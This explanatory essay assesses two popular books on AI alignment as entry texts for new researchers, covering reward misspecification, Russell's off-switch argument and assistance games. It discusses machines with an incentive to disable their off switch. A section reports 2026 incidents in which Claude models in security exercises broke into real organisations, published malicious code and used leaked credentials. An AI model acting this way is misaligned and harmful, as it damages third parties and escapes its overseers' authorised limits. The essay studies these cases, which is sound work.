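# Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem as Entry Texts for Alignment Researchers

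## What are the two books, and what could a newcomer read before them?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the research field that works on it. Two popular science books introduced the subject to general readers shortly before chatbots did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* on 8 October 2019. *The Alignment Problem: Machine Learning and Human Values*, by the writer Brian Christian, followed on 6 October 2020. There is little evidence, most of it indirect, on whether the books have also worked as entry texts, meaning works from which new researchers learn the field's problems, vocabulary and methods.

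### The books and the work behind them

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. It is the standard account of the foundation of AI that Russell argues is mistaken in *Human Compatible*. The textbook's first edition, from 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section reached no firm conclusions, and that by 2013 he had come to think the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He first presented his ideas in public that November, to an audience of mostly retired non-scientists at an art gallery in south London.

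The book draws on older research. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that people at Berkeley had worked for a little over 20 years on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the reward function (the rule that scores a machine's behaviour) that would explain someone's observed behaviour. Russell claims the method happens to suit alignment, though it wasn't invented for that purpose. He also directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the book on publication day in *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019).

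*Human Compatible* has ten chapters and about 256 pages of main text. Chapters 1 to 3 discuss intelligence in humans and machines. Chapters 4 to 6 cover the problems that intelligent machines raise, especially how people can keep control of them. Chapters 7 to 10, a third of the main text, set out Russell's alternative, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what humans want. Forty pages of appendices introduce search, logic, probability and learning for readers who want the technical ideas. A 2023 reissue adds an afterword on developments since 2019.

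Christian is a writer with a degree in computer science and philosophy from Brown University and two earlier books on what computing teaches people about themselves. According to *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020), he based *The Alignment Problem* on four years of research and roughly one hundred interviews with machine-learning researchers. The book is 496 pages long and has three parts. "Prophecy" covers failures of existing systems, "Agency" covers the history of learning from reward, and "Normativity" covers methods for teaching machines what people want.

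The two books do not offer independent opinions. Christian had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley since 2012, and he wrote in a blurb for Russell's *Human Compatible* that no researcher had argued more persuasively about the risks of AI. Publicity for *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) quotes Russell calling it essential reading.

### Reward functions and the boat that went in circles

Both books assume that the reader can follow a few ideas from machine learning. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, whereas a programmer specifies the behaviour of ordinary software. In *Brian Christian*, an interview by Wood (2024), Christian described the alignment problem as the question of how anyone can be sure that the system is learning the right things from the right examples.

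The simplest case is supervised learning. Someone shows the system a picture and compares its answer ("dog") with the correct one ("cat"), and a procedure slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to bring its answer closer to the correct one. After many corrections, the system can label new pictures.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to act in ways that collect more reward. Christian explained why this is harder in *#92*, an episode of the podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). No teacher supplies the correct answer at each step. Each action changes what the system sees next, as a left turn in a maze does. The reward may also come long after the move that earned it, so the training procedure has to work out which earlier moves deserve credit.

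In symbols, call the situation at step $t$ the state $s_t$ and the system's choice the action $a_t$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each such pair. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in every state, and in the plainest version training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The designer's intent enters this expression only through $R$. If $R$ rewards something slightly different from what the designer wanted, the objective is misspecified, and a better search can make the outcome worse.

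The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about a system trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the system raced. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

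Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the whole course holds 40 targets of equal value and the lagoon yields three per lap. A boat that finishes the race collects at most 40, while one that circles the lagoon has 42 after fourteen laps and keeps collecting more. Given enough time, circling is the best policy under that reward function, and the learning algorithm has not malfunctioned.

DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a *shaping reward*, an intermediate reward that makes a task easier to learn, and adds that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns every position a number $\Phi(s)$, such as progress along the course, and gives the boat $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. (This is the version without discounting of later rewards.) Moving forward earns points and moving back loses the same points,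 so any closed loop adds up to zero. The CoastRunners targets instead give points on every lap without subtracting any.

The boat is weak evidence about dangerous AI, because it is one game, the failure was harmless, and anyone watching could see it. But the case does show that capable people, using a standard method and a reward function that looked reasonable, got behaviour that nobody wanted. Clark and Amodei concluded only that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants a system to do. They suggested letting the system imitate human players, having people judge its behaviour, or inferring a common-sense reward function from many similar games, though they warned that the inferred function could also go wrong in a new setting. Versions of the first two ideas later became central to the field. The boat is among the opening examples in Christian's book, according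 to the summary by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah (Shah (2020), in *The Alignment Problem*).

### What a newcomer could read in 2018

In 2018, a newcomer to alignment with a technical degree had plenty to read but little guidance on what order to read it in. The obvious book was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on the long-term risks of machines much more capable than people. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark covered related ground in a more cheerful tone and asked readers what future they would want. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that both books were full of interesting ideas, but that readers who already understood AI could extract them more easily. He said he wanted to explain AI and also propose a solution. He was promoting his own book at the time, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but it shows what gap he thought he was filling.

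For machine-learning researchers, the natural starting point was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors. It is a research agenda on accident risks in both the systems of the day and more advanced ones. Christian valued it because it turned abstract worries into problems that the machine-learning community could start work on at once. However, readers need to know machine learning already, and the paper is more a list of things to work on than a course.

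Beyond these, the material was scattered. Krakovna's (2016) *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* is a reading list meant to get people "up to speed on the main ideas", with additions from 2017. It has about three dozen entries: blog posts, recorded talks, interviews, research agendas and technical papers, plus links to five larger collections. Only two entries are books, *Superintelligence* and a short e-book by Stuart Armstrong. Three are talks or short pieces by Russell. The list also includes the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the paper on the off-switch game, a small model of whether a machine unsure of human preferences will let a person turn it off. The technical core of *Human Compatible* was therefore public before the book appeared, but a newcomer using this list had to find it in two of eighteen technical papers, each with at most a sentence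 or two of explanation.

Arbital's *AI alignment*, an undated page on a website of linked explanatory articles, said more bluntly, "A good introductory article or survey paper for this field does not presently exist." It recommended *Superintelligence* to complete beginners and Russell and Norvig's textbook to anyone with time to learn about AI in general. The page lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a current research area, so at least that part dates from 2016 or later. In an unanswered comment, one reader asked whether to begin with Bostrom or with the *AI-Foom Debate*, a long exchange of blog posts about how suddenly AI might surpass people.

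Arbital's verdict should be discounted somewhat. Krakovna's list includes eight technical overviews, among them a survey of research priorities, so the complaint must be about quality or coverage. Arbital was also presenting one school's view of the subject, with its own glossary and list of open problems, and what counts as a good introduction depends on what one thinks the field is. Still, both pages show that a determined reader could assemble an education, but that no single work led from the basic ideas of machine learning to current alignment research. When Shah reviewed *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020, he wrote that it functioned "like a well-organized literature survey", which is close to what Arbital had said was missing.

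The field was also so young that entering it was socially awkward. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that in 2016, people at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, got puzzled looks when they said they worked on safety. By late 2017 there was a day-long workshop on the subject.

### Whom Russell and Christian wrote for

In the preface of *Human Compatible*, Russell addresses a general audience but also hopes the book will help convince AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". On the podcast, he had a separate message for each group. He said AI researchers should stop building machines around a fixed objective that the machine treats as fully known. The public, including people interested in policy, should understand AI as a set of technologies with a particular design behind them, not as "magic juice" for start-ups. The host, Lucas Perry, proposed a third audience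 of academics in fields such as economics, sociology and moral philosophy, whose help is needed to solve the problem. Russell agreed, explaining that a machine that learns preferences from behaviour has to allow for people's irrationality, and a machine that serves many people has to weigh their interests against each other.

In 2016, Christian saw a gap between *Superintelligence*, which warned of long-term risk, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which warned of the harm algorithms were already doing. He thought the two communities were converging on one research agenda and wanted to report on their work. He also thought public discussion of AI lacked teaching, so he included what he called a "crash course" in machine learning. He sees himself as an ambassador from computer science to the general public, and was surprised to find computer scientists among his keenest readers,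 since he supposed they already knew much of the story. Asked how people in science, engineering and medicine could use the book, he told Hamilton (2024), in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that he hoped to give "a kind of machine-learning 101" to people such as a judge suddenly faced with risk scores, a doctor with an unreliable diagnostic model, or a policymaker facing technical questions beyond their expertise.

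None of these descriptions includes a student deciding whether to go into alignment research. Perry came nearest when he asked Russell what was at stake and mentioned "potential researchers who might be brought in" by the book, but Russell discussed only the stakes. This doesn't settle how such students used the books, since readers can ignore an author's intentions, as Christian's computer scientists did. It does mean that neither author would have failed by his own standard if his book didn't train researchers.

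### Four things a book can do for a future researcher

"It got me into the field" can mean several things, and the boat helps to separate them.

A book can give readers their first exposure to the problem by teaching them that a machine trained to score points in a boat race may chase points at the expense of the race. A newspaper article can do this too. A reader who is persuaded also believes that the same kind of failure in a far more capable system would matter a great deal, and that working on it is a sensible use of a career. People can know about the boat for years without being persuaded.

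A reader who is oriented in the field can explain that the boat had a misspecified objective, name the remedies researchers have tried (demonstrations, human feedback and uncertainty about the reward), say roughly what is wrong with each, and choose which paper to read next. A reader with technical training can write a reward function for a small racing game, predict before running anything whether circling will get more reward than finishing, train the system, and prove that potential-based reward shaping removes the problem. Hardly anyone learns to do this from prose alone, because it takes exercises, code and usually someone to point out mistakes.

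Exposure, persuasion, orientation and training each require different evidence. Survey respondents who say they first heard of alignment from a book are evidence of exposure, and readers who changed degree or job because of one are evidence of persuasion. A place on a syllabus shows that a teacher expected the book to be useful, most often for orientation, but not what the students learned from it. Evidence of training would be work that readers could do only after reading the book.

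By their own accounts, Russell mainly wanted to persuade readers, while Christian mainly wanted to orient them. Christian told Hamilton that he wanted to supply "foundational concepts, vocabulary, and intuition". A full entry text has to orient its readers and at least start teaching them the methods, and neither author set out to do that much for people entering research.

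## How does Human Compatible argue that capable machines are dangerous, and what did critics answer?

Russell starts from a definition that his own textbook helped to spread, which holds that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. He calls the engineering practice built on this definition the standard model, in which people choose a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to reach it, as OpenAI's boat did with the CoastRunners score. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) finds the same approach in other fields, where control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise utility. He thinks the definition is reasonable for people, who have objectives of their own, but a mistake for machines, which get theirs from someone else.

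### From King Midas to the off switch

Russell calls the difficulty of stating an objective completely and correctly the "King Midas problem", after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. In his example, a very capable climate control system is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and calculates that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The objective doesn't mention people, so their deaths don't count against that solution. Russell thinks fixed objectives are fine in Go, where the rules define winning, but he sees very little chance that anyone could list everything that matters in the wider world.

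The gorilla problem is about power. Gorillas' habitat and survival depend on the decisions of a more intelligent species, and Russell asks whether people could keep their "supremacy and autonomy" among machines much more intelligent than they are. The comparison is imperfect because gorillas didn't design humans. As Rohin Shah wrote in a 2019 newsletter about the book, people design the machines, but they should then have a good argument that their design will avoid the gorillas' fate. Russell believes the standard model provides no such argument. He also doesn't expect people to stop building these machines. In 2022 he estimated that using general-purpose AI to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living would be worth $13.5 quadrillion in present value.

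Russell argues that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stay switched on, even without a fear of death or a built-in survival instinct, because it will fail at the goal otherwise. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He is answering the objection that someone would notice the problem and turn the machine off. Researchers call the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

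Russell put this in mathematical terms in a 2019 argument on Facebook with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at the company, and LeCun's co-author Tony Zador. A transcript survives as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Imagine a machine that gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability $p$, a person will switch it off on the way. The machine can also press a button that disables the person. Its expected rewards are

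$$\text{leave the person alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button: } 1$$

Pressing is better for any $p$ greater than zero. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and he is right within the model.

Zador objected that disabling people is risky, since others may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Let $c$ be the probability that pressing the button makes the delivery fail anyway. Pressing then gives a success probability of $1-c$, which exceeds $1-p$ only if $p > c$. Russell's "however small" therefore holds only if pressing the button carries no risk, and for any machine that people can easily overpower, $c$ will be much larger than $p$. This limits the argument, but less so as machines become more capable. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could avoid violence by putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied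 that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

One of LeCun's objections was that the machine has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single cup, but the incentive is far larger in continuing jobs, which are the ones people would most like to hand over. Suppose a machine earns 1 unit of reward a day for up to 1,000 days, with a 1 percent chance each day that someone switches it off for good before it earns that day's reward. Its expected total is about 99 units if it leaves the switch alone, and 1,000 if it can disable the switch without giving up any reward.

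LeCun mainly argued that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In the coffee model, a safeguard is a penalty $\lambda$ for pressing the button, and a large enough $\lambda$ makes pressing it a bad choice. However, the penalty applies only to behaviour that somebody thought to list. Locking the kitchen door also keeps the person away from the switch, and it carries no penalty until someone adds one. The coffee argument is therefore alarming only if people can't write a complete list of penalties. That is the King Midas problem again, which is alarming only if they can't correct the list later.

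LeCun thought people could correct a badly chosen objective. He said Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell said this proved his own point, because a competent company had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used. Facebook did choose badly, but it could change the objective because its ranking software did not resist. The example shows that skilled people misspecify objectives at large scale, but not whether a machine would resist correction.

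The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suggested that the remaining disagreement was partly about how much risk is acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability that people can fix the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept a 0.1 percent chance of failure when human survival is at stake.

### The chimpanzee and the asteroid

Russell devotes a chapter to answering sceptics, which he adapted for a magazine in October 2019 as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Some of the arguments he addresses are easy to rebut, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, but others deserve more attention.

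Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people allow it.

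The reply works against Kelly's conclusion but not his premise, which Russell accepts. In 2022 Russell wrote that a single scale of intelligence is "completely inapplicable" to AI, and that there will be no one moment when machines overtake people. He needs only the weaker claim that a machine could be better than people at the particular abilities that decide who controls what. The chimpanzee example shows that such abilities exist, but not that machines will acquire them.

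Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He also thinks Ng's analogy is wrong, since companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He thinks a better analogy is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

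The asteroid comparison, though, assumes that researchers know roughly what they have to stop, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. LeCun complained in the Facebook debate that without even the beginnings of a design for autonomous, intelligent machines, people were "arguing about the sex of angels". This is a better objection than Ng's because it grants that the danger may be real but denies that early work would be aimed at the right target. It was much stronger in 2019 than it is now that researchers have capable AI agents to study.

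Some sceptics say that superintelligence will never arrive. Russell quotes a 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, that called superhuman robots probably impossible. He asks what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The computer scientist Newport (2026) is more careful in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says nobody knows whether such machines are possible, that they are many key innovations away if they are, and that scaling up language models won't produce them. Russell's question about atoms doesn't answer this, because something can be physically possible and still a long way off. Russell himself thought in 2022 that general-purpose AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs. But his argument doesn't depend on a date. It assumes only that people will keep trying and might succeed.

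### Would a more intelligent machine know better?

Some critics disputed the idea that a machine could be excellent at planning yet fail to see what people care about. In *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), a review for *Nature*, the ethicist David Leslie doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever appear. He also said he struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's hypothetical machine that removes acid from the oceans by a method that suffocates humanity.

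In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, like Leslie, object to the species comparison. They class AI with electricity and the internet, not as a separate, highly autonomous species. But Russell could drop the gorilla comparison and keep the coffee argument, which assumes only a capable planner with a fixed goal.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a *New York Times* essay, the computer scientist Mitchell (2019) argues that such a planner may be a fantasy. She says human intelligence is tightly integrated, and nobody can easily separate its reasoning from its emotions, desires and sense of self. Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine with all the flexibility of a human mind and all the speed and precision of a computer, but without common sense. Mitchell thinks these qualities may not combine. She cites the cognitive scientist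 Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer could add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons also calculate rapidly, but people can't use that speed to total a grocery bill.

On Mitchell's view, a generally intelligent machine's objectives will develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through contact with human society, rather than being inserted by people. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how the machine pursues them. Mitchell admits that she can't prove this. The best reason to believe it is that humans, the only general intelligence anyone has studied, learn what they want and how to behave as they learn to think. A machine that could outmanoeuvre a whole society would also need a detailed understanding of people, so the ignorance of the machine in Russell's climate example seems odd.

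The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people. In his chapter, Russell replies that the machine may well understand this, but if its objective gives no weight to those problems, understanding them won't change what it does. He adds that making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17. The general claim, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

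Mitchell's phrase "common sense, values and social judgment" combines two abilities, knowing what people want and acting on that knowledge. Mitchell expects machines to acquire both together, while Russell says a machine could have the first without the second.

Real systems provided some evidence in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had several of them take part in cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and published an alignment assessment that withdrew part of this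 explanation, concluding instead that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the run, the model mostly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

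Anthropic first checked whether the model could tell the difference. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and they judged 79 percent to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion in about 1 percent of its actions, so it had the ability but seldom used it.

A second experiment bears more directly on Mitchell's claim. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the code and added stronger evidence that the servers were real. The model noted that its target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent.

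Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one, and attacked almost without questioning that assumption.

These results favour Russell's reply to Brooks, though less strongly than the 45 percent figure suggests. When a line of output explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the code by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Knowledge did affect behaviour, but it had to be explicit and recent. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 percent when three turns of the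 model's own activity followed it.

Mitchell could fairly answer that these models are not generally intelligent. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), she describes current systems as inconsistent, poor at knowing when to be confident, and easy to manipulate with clever prompts. But if good judgment is part of what "general intelligence" means, her claim doesn't rule out harm from capable machines that lack such judgment. In the Anthropic incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models were able to break into company systems.

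The incidents don't support everything in Russell's argument either. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence, and in some cases the models tried to stop. This doesn't resemble a machine resisting being switched off. Anthropic also couldn't identify a single cause. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during reinforcement learning, so no misspecified reward clearly explains the behavior. Mitchell's account fits this better than Russell's, since nobody set recklessness as an objective and it somehow developed during training. These findings come from Anthropic's assessment of its own products, which relied partly on AI models to grade the transcripts. The company has asked METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate.

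### Two complaints about present harms

Dihal (2020) reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* and liked much of it, including its explanations of AI. Her main objection was that too many people write about superintelligence when existing AI already causes problems such as algorithmic injustice, threats to privacy and heavy electricity use. Russell ends his chapter on the sceptics with a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander about how both sides want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and neither wants to panic. Dihal agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but emphasised "a few".

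Dihal's objection is about priorities, so it can be right even if every step of Russell's reasoning holds. It depends on how likely each danger is. Dihal judged superintelligence within a generation to be a significantly lower risk than catastrophic warming or a world war, but gave no estimates. Russell's best answer is that present and future harms can share a cause. If a recommendation system and a superintelligent planner both go wrong because someone gave them an incomplete objective, work on objectives helps with both. That answer doesn't cover everything on Dihal's list, since a data centre can use too much electricity while doing exactly what its owner wants.

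Alexander had nearly the opposite worry. His early 2020 review on Slate Star Codex was enthusiastic, though he isn't a neutral judge, since the book cites his blog and borrows his joke. He admired how normal Russell made the subject sound. He thought this worked because readers already believe that AI is causing trouble through deepfakes, biased algorithms (which Christian treats at length), job losses and social media that makes people more extreme. In his view, Russell only had to add that future AI would cause worse trouble of the same kind.

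Alexander thought the evidence for several of these harms was weak. Deepfakes had been available for a couple of years with little effect beyond pornography. He had never seen anyone show that algorithms are in general more biased than people, and the data didn't suggest that automation was destroying jobs. One study found that social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and others found that YouTube's recommendations didn't tend to radicalise viewers, though they tested only the version of the algorithm then in use. He granted that Russell's text included most of these qualifications, but thought only a careful reader would find them. He feared that people who join every panic about AI might "cry wolf one too many times" and have no credibility left when it matters.

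Alexander's verdicts on deepfakes and jobs describe the world of 2020 and may not have lasted. His point about social media matters more, because social media is Russell's main real-world example of a misspecified objective doing serious damage. Russell claims that systems built to maximise clicks learned to change users' preferences, making people more predictable and politically more extreme, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". LeCun confirmed that Facebook maximised clicks, but the studies Alexander cites, though limited, are evidence against the claim that such systems changed people's politics.

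## What does Human Compatible propose, and how does an assistance game work?

Russell wants designers to build machines whose job is to give people what they want, and which start out unsure what that is. He proposes this instead of writing a better objective for the news feed or the climate machine. Chapter 7 of *Human Compatible* sets out the proposal as three principles. Chapter 8 states them mathematically, using two papers that his group at Berkeley first released in 2016.

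### Three principles for designers

In paraphrase, Russell's principles are:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine doesn't know exactly what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about what they prefer.

The list looks like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, though Russell says the parallel is a coincidence. Asimov's fictional robots have to obey their laws, whereas Russell wrote his principles for researchers and developers and says explicitly that they are not laws for AI systems to follow. The designer is supposed to follow them by giving the machine a problem in which the person's preferences are an unknown quantity. A programmer who instead typed the first principle into a machine would still have to define "human preferences" for it, and the King Midas problem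 would return.

Russell uses "preferences" in a broad sense. Suppose someone could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life they might lead, and then say which life they would rather have. Their preferences cover everything that could affect that choice, including the distant future and what happens to other people.

The first principle gives the machine no reason of its own to survive. It might still protect itself, but only for people's sake, such as to stay useful to them or spare its owner the cost of repairs. The third principle ties preferences to behaviour, which a machine can observe. Russell argues that a preference which could never affect any choice, even a hypothetical one, would probably be meaningless. He counts many things as behaviour, including books, films and the way people arrange their rooms. For example, people put vases in the middle of tables because they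 don't want them to fall and break.

Russell answers two common objections. The first is that somebody, probably a well-off Western scientist, will have to choose whose values go into the machine. Russell replies that nobody should put values in. The machine should instead learn a separate model of each person's preferences, which means billions of models. The second objection is that a machine that learns from people will pick up their vices. He answers that criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's education should learn that he badly wants them educated, and look for a way to help that doesn't hurt anyone else. Russell admits that this doesn't deal with people who actively want others to suffer.

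The bribery example depends on a technical step, which is getting from what someone did to what they wanted.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning grew out of a conversation Russell had in 1997 with two colleagues, Michael Dickinson, who studied the wing motions of fruit flies, and Bob Full, who had built a small treadmill for cockroaches. They wanted to train a simulated insect to move like a real one, but reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knew what flies and cockroaches were optimising. Later, while walking to the supermarket down a sloping, uneven road, Russell noticed how the ground changed his gait. He realised that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward function behind it.

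The inverse problem takes a policy $\pi$ and searches for a reward function $R$ under which $\pi$ would have been the best choice. Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they called degeneracy. For example, a function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. To work around this, they picked the reward function that makes the observed policy stand out most from the alternatives. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

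A later approach, and the one Russell explains in the book, is to keep many candidate reward functions and update their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Russell's example is a robot that is uncertain whether a woman called Harriet prefers aisle seats on planes. The airline offers her a window seat and she accepts it without opening the seat map. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robot initially assigns equal probability to her strongly preferring the aisle and to her not caring. Someone with a strong preference would skip the map 20 percent of the time, and someone indifferent 80 percent. After Harriet skips it, the robot should lower the probability that she has a strong preference from 50 to 20 percent.

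Pieter Abbeel, Ng and others used the method to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements fails because the wind is different each time, so their algorithm inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly and followed it. According to Russell, the results were better than the expert's.

### Why Russell's group moved to a game

If Harriet wants coffee in the morning, a robot that infers her reward function and adopts it as its own would want coffee for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this the obvious flaw in using inverse reinforcement learning for alignment. It is easy to fix by having the robot maximize Harriet's reward, so that it wants her to get the coffee.

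Their second objection is harder to deal with. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from her will behave differently. In Russell's example, a surgeon with a robot trainee explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid, and describes what she would do if something went wrong. All of this slows the operation down. A learner that assumes maximum efficiency could only explain this behavior by inferring that surgeons value talking for its own sake.

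So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included Abbeel and Russell, modelled both parties as players in one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and Russell now calls it an assistance game. Formally, it is a tuple

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The table explains each part and shows what it stands for in their small example, in which a human and a robot make office supplies.

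| Part | Meaning | In the office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | States of the world | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
| $\mathcal{A}^H$, $\mathcal{A}^R$ | Actions open to the human and to the robot | What each can make in a turn |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions | The new items join the pile |
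| $\Theta$ | Possible values of the preference parameter $\theta$, which only the human observes | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward, shared by both players | $\theta$ for each paperclip and $1-\theta$ for each staple |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Starting probabilities, which both players know | Every value of $\theta$ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | Discount on later rewards | 1, so later items count in full |

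The game starts with a random draw of a starting state and a value of $\theta$. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions, and observe each other's choice. They receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it directly. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, so it has to learn about $\theta$ from what the human does.

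Rohin Shah pointed out that each of the three principles corresponds to a part of this definition. The first is the shared reward, the second is the hidden $\theta$, and the third is the robot's assumption that the human chooses actions that serve the reward. Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled an assistant that has to guess a user's hidden goal, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits them with introducing assistance games. But their model treated the user as part of the environment, while this definition makes her a player, which gives her a reason to teach the robot.

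$R$ has no term for teaching or asking questions, but both can increase the reward that the human and robot share. The human teaches because her total reward includes the results of the robot's later actions, so giving up a little reward now can increase that total if it makes the robot more useful. The robot has reason to ask, or to watch closely, because a better estimate of $\theta$ lets it get more of their shared reward.

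Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the first half of this in a simulated grid world. A demonstrator steered a robot around the grid, and the robot then had to collect reward alone. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator, which planned for what the robot would infer, visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots did better on every measure after the instructive demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but not whether people teach this way.

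Solving such a game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. When two players each have private information, general methods take doubly exponential time. Here the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. The robot then only needs to track the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$.

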